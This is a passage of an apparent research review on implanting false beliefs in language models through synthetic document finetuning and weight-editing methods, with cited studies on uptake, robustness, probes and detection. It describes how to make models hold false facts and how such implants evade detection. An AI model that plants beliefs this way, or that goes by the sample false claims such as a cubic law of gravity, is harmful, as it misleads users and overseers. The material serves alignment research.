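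Refusals also complicate the comparison. On open-ended questions about the two groups of events, the unmodified model refused about half the time, saying the event fell after its cutoff, while the trained model refused about 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues scored only the questions the model answered, so the scores before and after training cover different sets of questions.

The groups differ in more than plausibility. All eight event claims concern single news stories, while three of the four egregious claims are general rules about cooking, physics or mathematics. Some of these rules, such as the cubic law, are connected to much more of a model's other knowledge than a news story is. The low scores for egregious claims could come from a low prior, from these connections or from both.

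Wang and colleagues also tried putting the universe context in the system prompt without any training. This worked at least as well as SDF for plausible claims but much worse for the more egregious ones. Implausibility therefore reduced the effectiveness of prompting more than that of SDF, so its effect depends on the method as well as the claim.

### Twenty-four claims in indirect tasks

Slocum and colleagues extended the comparison to 24 claims and added subtle technical falsehoods as a fourth category. They implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each. They compared the trained model with the unmodified model, a model with the claim in its system prompt and a model edited with AlphaEdit.

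They were looking for generality, meaning that the model applies a claim in situations where nobody has stated it. They used three tests:

| Test | What the model does | Example for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Completes practical work to which the claim is relevant | Write code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Answers a question about a direct consequence of the claim | Which temperature-related safety rules should a commercial bakery follow? |
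| Fermi estimate | Makes a rough calculation that depends on the claim through several steps | How much should a bakery budget for equipment maintenance? |

Slocum and colleagues explain that in the last example, the operating temperature affects how long an oven lasts, which affects the maintenance budget. For all three tests, Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response better fitted the false claim or the true one.

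On downstream tasks, the models trained with SDF often acted on the implanted claims in every category except the egregious one. They also applied the claims in causal questions and Fermi estimates, sometimes when the question was only distantly related to the claim. A false law of gravity, for instance, changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. The unmodified model already scored high on after-cutoff claims because the researchers had again chosen surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria.

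In one transcript, the researchers asked the model trained on the Fibonacci claim to repair a trading algorithm, and told it that retail traders seemed to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. The model recommended Fibonacci models of trader behavior, wrote the ratios 0.236, 0.382 and 0.618 into its code, and cited Dr Marconi's research. The training documents were ordinary prose rather than requests to fix code, so the model had applied the claim in a quite different setting.

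This example is limited evidence that the implanted story influenced the model, because the request supplied part of the claim. Chart analysts also use Fibonacci levels in practice, so an unmodified model might have suggested them too. The citation of an invented researcher is stronger evidence of that influence.

Dropping ambiguous responses may also raise some scores. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 fit the false claim, 10 fit the true one and 50 are ambiguous. Its score is 40 out of 50, or 80%, although it clearly used the false claim in only 40% of its answers. If an egregious claim makes a model hedge more often, this scoring would understate how much the claim's egregiousness reduces uptake.

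Models given the claim only in their system prompt also did well on the generality tests, but when challenged, they gave up the claim much more readily than fine-tuned models did. A high generality score therefore does not show that a model believes the claim.

Egregious claims also produced poor results on downstream tasks when they were introduced by prompting, which changes no weights, so a fault in the fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation. Practical tasks may draw on knowledge that neither method changes. For example, a model writing an orbital simulation has been trained on many programs that contain the inverse square law, so it may use the true formula even when the documents or the prompt gave a different one.

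*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training a model on liberal or conservative conversations shifted its answers less on questions further from the training topics, although it still affected behavior on a separate task. Political attitudes are not facts, but the result is a reason to test implanted claims with questions at several distances from the training topics.

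### Predicting uptake from prior probability

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether they could predict SDF's success from the unmodified model. They used the two predictors described earlier, the log probability of the false option in a two-way choice and the model's own plausibility rating. For each measure of belief, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating each predictor to the trained model's score on the 24 claims.

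The log probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures (r² near 0.6). The rating predicted less well, perhaps because a large share of the claims fit the midpoint of its scale, "false but conceivable".

This test avoids the circularity of sorting claims by hand, and anyone planning to implant a claim could use it as a quick check. But 24 claims are too few to estimate the strength of the relationship very precisely. If the claims were a random sample and r² behaved like an ordinary squared correlation, an observed value of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.8.

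The researchers also chose the claims from four categories, ranging from plausible to absurd, rather than at random, and including many extreme cases tends to raise r². Much of the fit might come from the difference between the two extremes, the after-cutoff claims and the egregious ones. In that case, anything else that separates those groups, such as how much other knowledge depends on a claim, could predict success about as well. Finding the same relationship within each category would be more convincing, but it would require many more claims.

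Another problem is that the outcome is the trained model's score, not the change that training produced. The prior would have predicted this score very well even if training had done nothing, as with Ge and colleagues' correlations for locate-and-edit methods. SDF clearly had an effect, since it implanted many claims that the unmodified model rejected. But a method that treated every claim alike would also produce an S-shaped curve. The table shows this for a hypothetical method that adds 5 to the log-odds of every false answer, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

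| Type of claim | Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary after-cutoff event | 0.70 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.997 |
| Before-cutoff event | 0.05 | −2.9 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Egregious claim | 0.001 | −6.9 | −1.9 | 0.13 |

The method succeeds with the first two claims and fails with the third, although the training is equally strong for all three. The after-cutoff claim gains only about 0.3 in probability because it started high, while the before-cutoff claim gains 0.84. The prediction result is therefore compatible with a model that has no special resistance to implausible claims and simply gives them a lower probability at the start. To demonstrate resistance, researchers would have to show that implausible claims gain less in log-odds from the same training.

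Some of the remaining 40% or so of the variation must be noise in the scores, but some may come from other properties of a claim that affect uptake, such as how strongly it conflicts with related knowledge.

### What else the training changes

SDF can also make a model bring up the implanted subject when nobody has asked about it, which Slocum and colleagues call increased salience. In one test they implanted a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, in which the drug produced strong trial results and won unanimous approval. When they asked the trained model for advice about choosing a career in healthcare policy, it used Relyvrio as an example. When they asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it suggested a character who was reviewing the Relyvrio results and whose sister had died of ALS.

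These effects were strongest when the researchers trained on synthetic documents alone. Adding web pages reduced them, and adding the masked tag reduced them further. With both measures, the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the unmodified model. Neither measure greatly weakened belief in the claim, so the high belief scores do not seem to depend on the model's tendency to bring the subject up.

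In one test by Slocum and colleagues, implanted subjects were salient to models, but the models gave no sign of regarding the claims as false. When told that they had just been trained on something false and asked what it was, models trained without these measures sometimes named the implanted subject. But they named it about as often when told that the information was true. Asking whether a model had any surprising beliefs uncovered the claim more effectively, probably because the synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

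Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on any narrow subject also leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that researchers can use simple tools to identify the subject from them. This is a problem for anyone using SDF to build test models with hidden properties, because the training may make those properties too easy to find.

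General ability seems to decline little if the training goes well. Wang and colleagues found no substantial loss in Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3.3 70B on tests of reasoning, knowledge and safety. GPT-4o mini lost much more, which they attribute to how they had to train it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed training only on a chatbot's replies, so they presented each document as the reply to a user who had typed the tag. In a separate experiment, they trained models on false instructions for dangerous activities such as making ricin. The models' score on HarmBench, a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

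Standard tests of ability can miss other kinds of damage. In *Grafting* (2026), Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model can tell real things from invented ones, and *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* applied it to models trained with SDF. The test gives the model an incomplete text such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compares the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The score is the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, with each average taken over several wordings and system prompts. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Some of the fictional things are famous, like Hogwarts, and others, such as a mineral called orrenite, are newly invented, so the model cannot have read about them.

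Versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, each trained with SDF on one false fact, lost the original model's ability to make this distinction, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within noise of the original's. A second kind of model, trained on documents about many facts with each fact stated in the prompt, kept most of the ability. But its training data also included true facts and ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, and these additions may explain part of the difference.

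SDF documents are full of invented people, institutes and discoveries, so training on them might make a model more ready to accept invented things in general. This could account for some of the apparent uptake of an implausible claim. One result in the same study suggests that the effect is limited. The researchers used a method that translates a model's internal activations into words. When a model trained with SDF dealt with a false fact that had not been part of its training, words such as "false" and "wrong" still appeared. They appeared much less for the false fact it had been trained on.

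## Whether implanted facts survive reasoning, challenge and further training

A model that gives the true answer after an edit may never have taken up the false claim, or it may have taken it up and failed to keep it. To tell which happened, researchers need to ask a short, direct question straight after the edit, then test the claim again under the strain of a long answer, a chain of reasoning, a hostile question or more training. Of these, only more training changes the weights. If the old fact comes back during a long answer, it was still in the model, and the edit had only made the new answer more probable in some contexts.

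### Short answers and long ones

An edit that holds for one sentence can fail over a paragraph, because ROME chooses the new value based only on what the model predicts directly after a short prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in". If the edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model may still connect the tower with the 1962 World's Fair and the monorail, which it learned about together with Seattle. A long description is likely to mention one of these, which raises the probability of "Seattle" in the next sentence. The risk grows with the length of the answer. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of bringing back the old location, a twenty-sentence answer would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once.

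Edits made with ROME and MEMIT can also fail on multi-step questions. The edit takes effect when the model processes the words "Space Needle". A question about "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" doesn't contain those words, so the model may answer it from associations that the edit didn't change. A chain of thought can help if the model writes out the tower's name, which triggers the edit, but it can hurt if the model starts by writing old facts that point to Seattle.

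Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Propagation and Pitfalls*, examined such failures in the models of the time. They assembled 5,037 questions that require a model to compare, sort, count, add or subtract facts. For instance, they swapped supporting facts about the Pittsburgh Penguins and the Chicago Blackhawks, then checked whether the model's answer changed to say that the Penguins had won more Stanley Cups. Fine-tuning and MEMIT both did badly on Tülu models of up to 33 billion parameters, with scores close to zero on some kinds of question.

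The models' written reasoning pointed to more than one cause. Every editing method made the models worse at recalling the facts they needed, and MEMIT also damaged their writing, sometimes turning it into nonsense. A model that writes nonsense has failed to use the new fact without going back to the old one.

### Free writing and reasoning models

Later work showed that the usual tests had hidden many failed edits. In many editing studies, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer while the model predicts the next one, a practice called teacher forcing. If the target is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" even when it would have written something else. The test also ignores anything beyond the length of the target. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models write freely to a natural stopping point and had another model judge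 the whole answer. On QAEdit, their new set of questions, six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

That average includes two methods that store edits in added components and did very badly. The more familiar methods did better, as these success rates for single edits to Llama-3-8b show:

| Method | CounterFact, usual test | CounterFact, free writing | QAEdit, usual test | QAEdit, free writing |
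|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 91.6% | 100% | 56.0% |
| ROME (refined version) | 99.9% | 87.7% | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 99.8% | 88.2% | 96.7% | 64.9% |

CounterFact implants false claims, while QAEdit corrects answers that the model had got wrong, so most of QAEdit's new answers should be true. The results show that edits often fail even when the new answer is true. CounterFact's false claims held up better when the model wrote freely, but this doesn't show that falsehoods are easier to implant, because many CounterFact answers are short names of cities, languages or sports, which are easier to reproduce than a person's full name.

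In the failures that Yang and colleagues show, the edited models also don't return to an old belief. One model gave the right name and then repeated it over and over. Another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd."

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of edited models reverting to the old fact as they reason. It tested edits on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Single edits succeeded 43% of the time with AlphaEdit and 36% with ROME, while the unedited model gave the target answer 3% of the time. After a sequence of edits, AlphaEdit's success rate was 46% on this model and 69% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. In case studies, the edit could make the model produce the right next token, but the reasoning that followed often returned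 to the outdated fact. Sometimes the model made up a plausible explanation that kept its reasoning coherent.

The same reasoning model succeeded 85% of the time when a retrieval system put the new fact into its context. Since it could reason from these facts in context, its trouble with edited weights is hard to explain as rejection of the facts.

An edit can disrupt a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't revert to the old fact. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared reasoning paths before and after an edit on 300 multi-step questions. An ideal edit would change the answer to a step but leave the sequence of steps the same, giving a similarity close to 1. None of the methods tested exceeded 0.65.

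*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits with negated questions, for which the new answer would be wrong, and concluded that most of editing's apparent success comes from shortcuts. An edit that mainly links a subject to a word gives the model little it can use in a chain of thought. Standard tests can miss this too, because they check only the final answer. *CRANE* (2026) therefore uses a judge model to inspect the whole chain in reasoning models that handle images and text.

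These experiments show that edited models go back to old facts, but they provide little evidence on whether models do so more readily when the new fact is absurd, because none was designed to compare plausible and implausible claims. Ren and colleagues come closest. They report consistent trends for high-confidence and low-confidence facts, but only in their analysis of how performance declines over long runs of edits.

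### Distrust, critique and debate

Slocum and colleagues did compare categories of claim. They put prompted, AlphaEdit-edited and SDF-trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B through three challenges:

- A system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles.
- The researchers showed the model a text that agreed with the implanted claim and asked what was false in it.
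- Over four turns of conversation, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and tried to persuade the model that the claim was false.

Claims introduced by prompting or AlphaEdit held up poorly. Claims implanted with SDF held up better, with some egregious claims the main exception. Telling SDF models to distrust their recent training lowered belief only slightly. The models usually failed to find the falsehood in a text unless the claim was among the least plausible, and in the debate they often argued back, citing details from the invented story.

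Information about the method did not reduce models' belief in the false claims either. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post by Wang and colleagues that introduced SDF before implanting the claims. They gave other models the post in the system prompt after SDF.

Egregious claims survive challenges less well, which fits the idea that models hold implausible beliefs less firmly. However, the challenges are also harder on implausible claims. An instruction to answer from common sense favours whatever the model found plausible before training, and an opponent in a debate has better arguments against some claims than others.

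The opponent can cite the planets against the cubic law of gravity, for example. Under an inverse cube law, the time a planet in a circular orbit takes to go round the Sun grows with the square of its distance. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so if the Earth's year stayed the same, Neptune would take about 900 years to complete an orbit, but it actually takes about 165. If the claim is that Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf, the opponent can do little more than insist that he joined. Two claims that training had implanted equally firmly could therefore get different scores in the debate.

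A similar problem affects the gravity model's two conflicting results. The model needs a formula to solve a physics problem, and the training documents supply one. But the critique prompt implies that something in the passage is wrong, so the model has to pick out the statement it finds least likely. A cubic law of gravity stands out more than a golfer's career decision. It would help to know how often the same model finds fault with a passage in which every statement is true.

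Even so, the gravity result shows that the model could still recognise the cubic law as false after training. It had also taken up the claim at least in part, since it applied the cubic law without being told to. The true law and the false one seem to coexist in the model, and the wording of the task affects which one it uses.

### Longer reasoning

If the true law is still in the model, more thinking might help the model recall it. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with six implanted facts: two egregious, two subtle and two before-cutoff. They varied the amount of thinking by asking for 0 to 30 steps, requesting increasingly rigorous analysis, telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day, or enforcing exact token budgets. To enforce the budgets, they cut off traces that ran too long and blocked the marker that ends the thinking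 when a trace was too short. In every case they told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether the claim contradicted other facts.

Thinking longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had a negligible effect on belief in the false claims. The researchers stopped there because the model only repeated itself beyond that point. The result was similar for each category, though each had only two facts. Extra thinking also did little when the researchers showed the model the complete true and false accounts and asked which was more likely.

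The model changed sides within a trace in 10% of cases or fewer. These switches usually went from false to true on egregious facts and from true to false on more plausible ones. Plausibility therefore seems to influence the direction of the switches, but the overall effect is small. Even if 10% of all traces on an egregious fact switched from false to true and none switched the other way, belief in it would fall by only 10 percentage points.

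These results qualify the claim that reasoning undoes implanted facts, since the evidence for that claim comes mainly from weight edits. After a weight edit, much of the model's reasoning draws on knowledge the edit did not change. An SDF model's reasoning can also draw on the supporting evidence and consequences in its training documents. Further reasoning then tends to build on the conclusion the model reached early in the trace. The comparison is indirect because the two kinds of experiment used different models and facts.

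The experiment is weaker evidence of what a model with other habits could achieve by reasoning. Checking the claim against Neptune's orbit takes only a few lines, so it fits in a short trace, but a model also has to think of the check and then trust the result over the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training for reasoning gives models no incentive to criticise their deeply held beliefs, and they note that future training might.

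Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and found that belief in those facts stayed level or rose with model size. They suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data, which would strengthen belief in false claims as much as in true ones.

### Further training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after it has been edited. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects edits made with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. They edited models of up to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on question-answering tasks unrelated to the edits, covering 254 configurations.

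Fine-tuning weakened most edits, but the amount varied widely. When Llama 2 had to generate the new answer, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits fell from 93% to about 50% after fine-tuning with LoRA, and to 24% after fine-tuning all the weights. On the same test, the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J fell from 99% to about 85% with LoRA but stayed at 99% with full fine-tuning.

The choice of layers in later training also affected whether edits survived. After 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, edit success went from 96% to 98% when every layer was trained, but fell to 66% when only the edited layers were trained and to 72% when only the other layers were. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when fewer layers adapt, each has to change more, which disturbs the edits.

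Losing an edit does not always restore the original fact. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". In other cases the original answer did return, so measuring only the loss of the new answer does not show how often the original comes back.

Cheng and colleagues did not include plausibility as a variable in this study. Looking through examples by hand, they noticed that edits to common words, such as "English", "Islam" and "piano", tended to last, while edits to rare words tended to disappear. Their examples don't support the idea that absurd edits fade first, though a few selected examples can't settle the question. An edit that made Islam the official religion of Edwin of Northumbria, a seventh-century English king, survived, while one that correctly placed the lichen family Ramalinaceae in the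 order Lecanorales did not.

Cheng and colleagues found that edits that later disappeared had changed the models' internal activations less than edits that lasted, which suggests that the strength of an edit matters. If implausible claims tend to receive weaker edits, they might fade faster for that reason alone, but the researchers did not test this.

Later training can also weaken knowledge from a model's original training, so the loss of edited facts is more informative when compared with the loss of original ones. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) makes this comparison in GPT-2 XL and Llama3-8B. It reports that different kinds of later training affect edited and original facts differently, and that how vulnerable edited facts are can depend on the editing method.

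Further edits can do similar damage. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits to Llama-3-8b, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added later batches.

These findings may not carry over to SDF, which spreads a claim across thousands of varied documents. Le-Cascarino's *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a student project, tested this directly by inserting false claims with SDF in one phase and reversing them in another. It provides only weak evidence on whether implausible SDF beliefs fade faster than plausible ones, so that question remains open. The comparison covers 34 eligible questions, so a success rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points. The project also groups its outcomes by the theme of the claim and the style of framing, not by prior plausibility.

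A larger study would again need to compare changes in log-odds. Suppose that later training lowers the log-odds of both the after-cutoff and before-cutoff claims from the earlier hypothetical example by 3. The probability of the after-cutoff claim drops from 0.997 to 0.94, and that of the before-cutoff claim from 0.89 to 0.29. Judged by these probabilities, the more plausible belief seems to have survived and the less plausible one to have collapsed, although both lost the same amount in log-odds.

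### The dispute over belief tests

The gravity model passes one test of belief and fails another, so one could object that researchers can get either result by choosing the test. This objection is strongest against a simple yes-or-no answer to whether the model believes the fact. If models have a collection of belief-like tendencies, as argued in a replication of Wang and colleagues' work, different tests can measure different tendencies without any of the tests being wrong.

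A more serious difficulty is that a model may only be pretending to believe an implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues infer that SDF models are not simply pretending, because these models mostly hold their position under scrutiny, unlike the model the researchers told to pretend.

But the pretending model receives two conflicting instructions, and it may just follow the one about scrutiny. An SDF model has no instruction to pretend that it could abandon. If the training had taught it a habit of playing along, that habit might survive a request for careful thought. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against this possibility. They trained a model on chats with an explicit instruction to pretend, and when they removed the instruction, the model did not assert the false claims. Pretence does not seem to turn into belief when the training openly labels it, but this result doesn't show what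 happens without the label.

An implanted claim's resistance to challenge should be judged against that of true facts, since a persistent opponent might talk a model out of some of those too, especially obscure ones. If a model abandoned an implanted claim in 30% of debates and a true fact of similar obscurity in 25%, it would be treating the claim much like ordinary knowledge. The same 30% would suggest shallow belief if the model never abandoned the true fact.

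The right test depends on what the model is for. A safety researcher who wants a test model to act on a false belief during a task needs to know whether the belief affects its actions when nobody draws attention to it. The gravity model might be good enough for that. But if the experiment also requires the model to review documents for errors, it could immediately flag the false belief as an error.

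## How implanted facts are represented inside the model

A model may act as if a false claim were true without representing it as true. Researchers therefore also compare how the model represents implanted claims with how it represents facts from its original training, mainly using truth probes.

### How a truth probe works

To train a probe, researchers record a model's activations at one layer, usually at the last token, for many statements that they know to be true or false. In Llama 3.3 70B, each record is a list of 8,192 numbers. The researchers then fit a formula that turns each list into a probability that the statement is true:

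p = σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The product w·a is the sum of each activation times its weight. Adding b gives the log-odds that the statement is true, so the probe classifies a statement as true when this total is above zero. For example, with just two activations, a = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5 give a total of 1.5 and a probability of about 0.82.

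Logistic regression chooses the w and b that make the known labels most probable. A mass-mean probe is simpler and sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

True and false statements are linearly separable if some weights w and bias b make w·x + b positive for the activations x of every true statement and negative for those of every false one. If each statement had only two activations, a straight line could separate the true statements from the false ones on a plot. With three activations the boundary would be a flat plane, and the same definition applies with thousands.

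A probe's success in separating its training statements proves little, because in a space of 8,192 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always split 200 points into any two groups, even random ones. A probe is informative only if it also works on statements outside its training set, preferably on other subjects. Even then, the model may not use the information the probe finds. There is some evidence that models do use it for ordinary facts. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* cites experiments in which Marks and colleagues changed a model's judgements of truth by shifting activations along a probe's direction.

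### Most implanted claims register as true

Slocum and colleagues used logistic regression to train probes on layer 35 of the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama. The training data were 200 true and false statements built from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts people, companies, plants and other things into 14 categories. Each statement contained a sentence such as "Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a Colombian airline", followed by two categories and a choice of one of them. After checking that the probes also worked on other sets of simple statements, the researchers applied them to statements made from 40 two-option questions about each implanted claim. They turned each question into two statements, one ending with the true option and one with the false option.

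The score was the share of questions on which the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Random guessing would score 25%, and a probe that classified everything as true would score zero. Claims implanted with SDF or given in a system prompt mostly scored high, except for the most egregious ones. For most claims, then, the model's representation of the original fact had changed too, rather than the model only gaining a second acceptable answer. This agrees with the readings of SDF models' activations in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*.

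The high probe scores for prompted claims are puzzling, because models readily gave up those claims when challenged. A prompt might change what a model treats as true for the length of a conversation, or the probe might partly detect whether an answer matches the one the model was about to give. The probe's training statements all ended with a choice between two options, so a direction that marked the expected answer would have separated them well. The checks on other kinds of statement make this second explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

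Slocum and colleagues also told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false. Probe scores then fell more for prompted claims than for SDF claims, which matches the models' behaviour. In another test, they replaced the multiple-choice questions with short chats that stated the true or the false claim. SDF and prompted claims scored only moderately, while the unmodified model scored high. Since the unmodified model had not learned the false claims, the probe seems to work poorly on chats, and the finding about egregious claims depends mainly on the multiple-choice format.

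That finding also does not establish whether the model resists egregious claims. The probe classifies a claim as true if its log-odds are above zero and false if they are below, so training that raised every claim's log-odds equally could still leave the least plausible claims classified as false.

### A stricter probe

The standard probe was not trained on implanted claims, so it could test only whether those claims resemble true statements in general. Slocum and colleagues next used a method they call adversarial probing to look for any direction in the activations that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together in Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 documents for each fact, and added 20 facts that they did not train the model on. They then trained probes on layer 15 to separate true from false statements about 59 of these 60 subjects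 and tested each probe on the remaining subject, leaving out each subject in turn.

When Dustin Johnson's career is the subject left out, the probe still trains on 19 other implanted falsehoods, all labelled false. If implanted falsehoods share a feature that true statements lack, the probe can use that feature to detect the claim about Johnson without training on golf.

These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on all the after-cutoff claims and on three of the five before-cutoff claims. Slocum and colleagues describe the undetected claims as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge. However, they searched only one layer of one small model, and a search at other layers or with more examples might succeed.

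The failures on after-cutoff claims are not very surprising, because the model had little knowledge that could mark those claims as false. The before-cutoff claims are a better test because the original training data contradicted them. The sample is small, but the result of three out of five suggests that SDF can sometimes replace a modestly documented fact without leaving a detectable sign of falsehood.

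Some of the claims the probes detected were subtle, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself with methane. In the behavioural tests on the 70-billion-parameter model, claims of this kind mostly survived criticism and debate. So a claim can apparently be easy to detect in the activations and still hold up in conversation, although the two results come from models of different sizes. The tests also differed in how plausible a claim had to be to pass. Mainly the egregious claims failed the behavioural tests, while the adversarial probes detected nearly everything except false news stories.

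### Detection without disbelief

A probe can separate implanted falsehoods from truths without detecting that the model regards them as false. It could instead pick up on the claims' origin in machine-written text or on how recently the model learned them. Slocum and colleagues cite work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues which found that activations encode how recently a model learned something. The 20 implanted true facts controlled for both possibilities. They came from the same kind of documents in the same training run, so a probe that relied on either signal would have misclassified them as false. The untouched facts were used to check that the probe still classified ordinary knowledge correctly.

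The researchers then removed the implanted true facts from the probe's training set, so the probe could use any trace the documents had left. It became better at detecting before-cutoff claims, but two of them still registered as true to a substantial extent, and it detected none of the after-cutoff claims. SDF therefore leaves some traces unrelated to truth. Slocum and colleagues point out that a capable model that knew about SDF might use such traces to infer that a claim was suspect. This possibility matters to anyone building a test model, even if the model does not disbelieve the claim now.

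The control cannot remove a difference between documents about false facts and documents about true ones. One likely difference is how often they use words of surprise, which are common in synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe exploits these words. That would require documents about false facts to contain more of them than documents about true facts. The published word counts do not show whether this is the case, because they compare synthetic documents with web pages.

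If the explanation is right, part of the plausibility pattern comes from the documents. A language model writing about the egregious claim that honeybees can break the sound barrier will probably use more words of surprise than one writing about a golfer who turned down a contract. The probe could then detect the honeybee claim more easily even if the trained model accepted both claims equally. Researchers could test this by removing expressions of surprise from the documents and retraining the model.

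To find out what the probe was using, Slocum and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning. They trained a mass-mean probe on all 60 subjects, measured how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and examined the 20 strongest matches by hand. The table shows the features they illustrate. Positive values mean a feature points towards "true".

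| What activates the feature | Match with the probe |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 |
| "What if" questions that defy physics, such as a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light | −0.26 |
| Things that are normal or typical, especially in statistics | +0.34 |
| Labels in classification tasks, especially "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
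| Traditional, cautious or responsible choices | +0.31 |

The first two features are expected, since the probe also had to reject ordinary false statements about the untouched subjects. The features for normal things and cautious choices fit the explanation based on surprise.

The feature for hypothetical questions is harder to dismiss as a side effect of the wording. If a model represents the cubic law of gravity as it would a thought experiment, it might use the law to solve a problem without treating it as true, which would fit the gravity model's behaviour well. But the evidence for this is thin, because a match of 0.26 is modest, the researchers named the features by reading examples of text that activated them, and they did not test whether the probe still worked without this feature.

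The 40-fact model may also make implanted claims look more detectable than they usually are. Minder and colleagues found that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias that narrow training leaves in a model's activations, but also affected the strength of the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues left their usual web pages out of the 40-fact model's training data to save computation, so the bias was probably larger than in their other models.

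### What weight edits leave behind

Facts implanted by locate-and-edit methods are represented differently. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All*, ROME and MEMIT succeed by sending an amplified signal from the edited layers, which later layers attend to so heavily that the original fact no longer comes through. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the original answer before editing was 0.045, while that of the new answer after ROME edits was 0.87, so the edited fact was represented far more strongly than the original had been.

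The study's mask switched off 10% of the edited layer's weights. For 82% of the ROME edits to GPT-2 XL that the mask had not been trained on, this made the original answer more probable than the new one again. On two newer models the figures were 79% and 68%, the latter with 15% switched off. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate of the edits dropped from 98% to 38%. Since one mask reverses edits to many unrelated facts, the mark an edit leaves seems to come mostly from the editing method rather than from the particular claim.

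*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) used prompts to recover original facts from edited models without changing any weights. Across three models and five editing methods, prompts made of learned vectors recovered 80% of edited facts that were not used to train the prompts, and prompts made of ordinary text recovered 49%. The paper warns that this doesn't show that the old knowledge remains intact in any particular internal representation. The method also improved recall in unedited models by 54%, so part of its success may come from generally better recall.

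### Whether a strong prior protects a belief

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* directly tested whether a statement's prior affects its resistance to change. The blog post used SDF to implant its three claims (the cake recipe, the new dwarf planet and location-dependent mathematics) one at a time in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It measured beliefs with a mass-mean probe on the middle layer, trained on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. In the 8B model, this probe averaged 93.5% accuracy on other kinds of statements.

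For each claim, the author prepared 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements. For the dwarf planet's discovery, for example, one of the likelier statements was that schools had updated their science curricula. Across two models and three claims, this gave 360 measurements.

The post concludes that beliefs with very high or very low priors shift more than those in between. Belief rose most in statements with low priors and fell most in statements with high priors. The rank correlation between prior and shift averaged −0.67 for the expected consequences and −0.39 for their negations.

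This goes against the idea that a model's most confident beliefs are the hardest to change, but it does not contradict the finding that implausible claims are harder to implant, because the 360 statements tested other beliefs while the model learned the implanted claims. Some of the correlation comes from the measurement itself. A statement at 0.95 can fall a long way but can rise by only 0.05, and random error in the first reading makes extreme values appear to move back towards the middle. These effects are unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because the unrelated statements showed no systematic trend.

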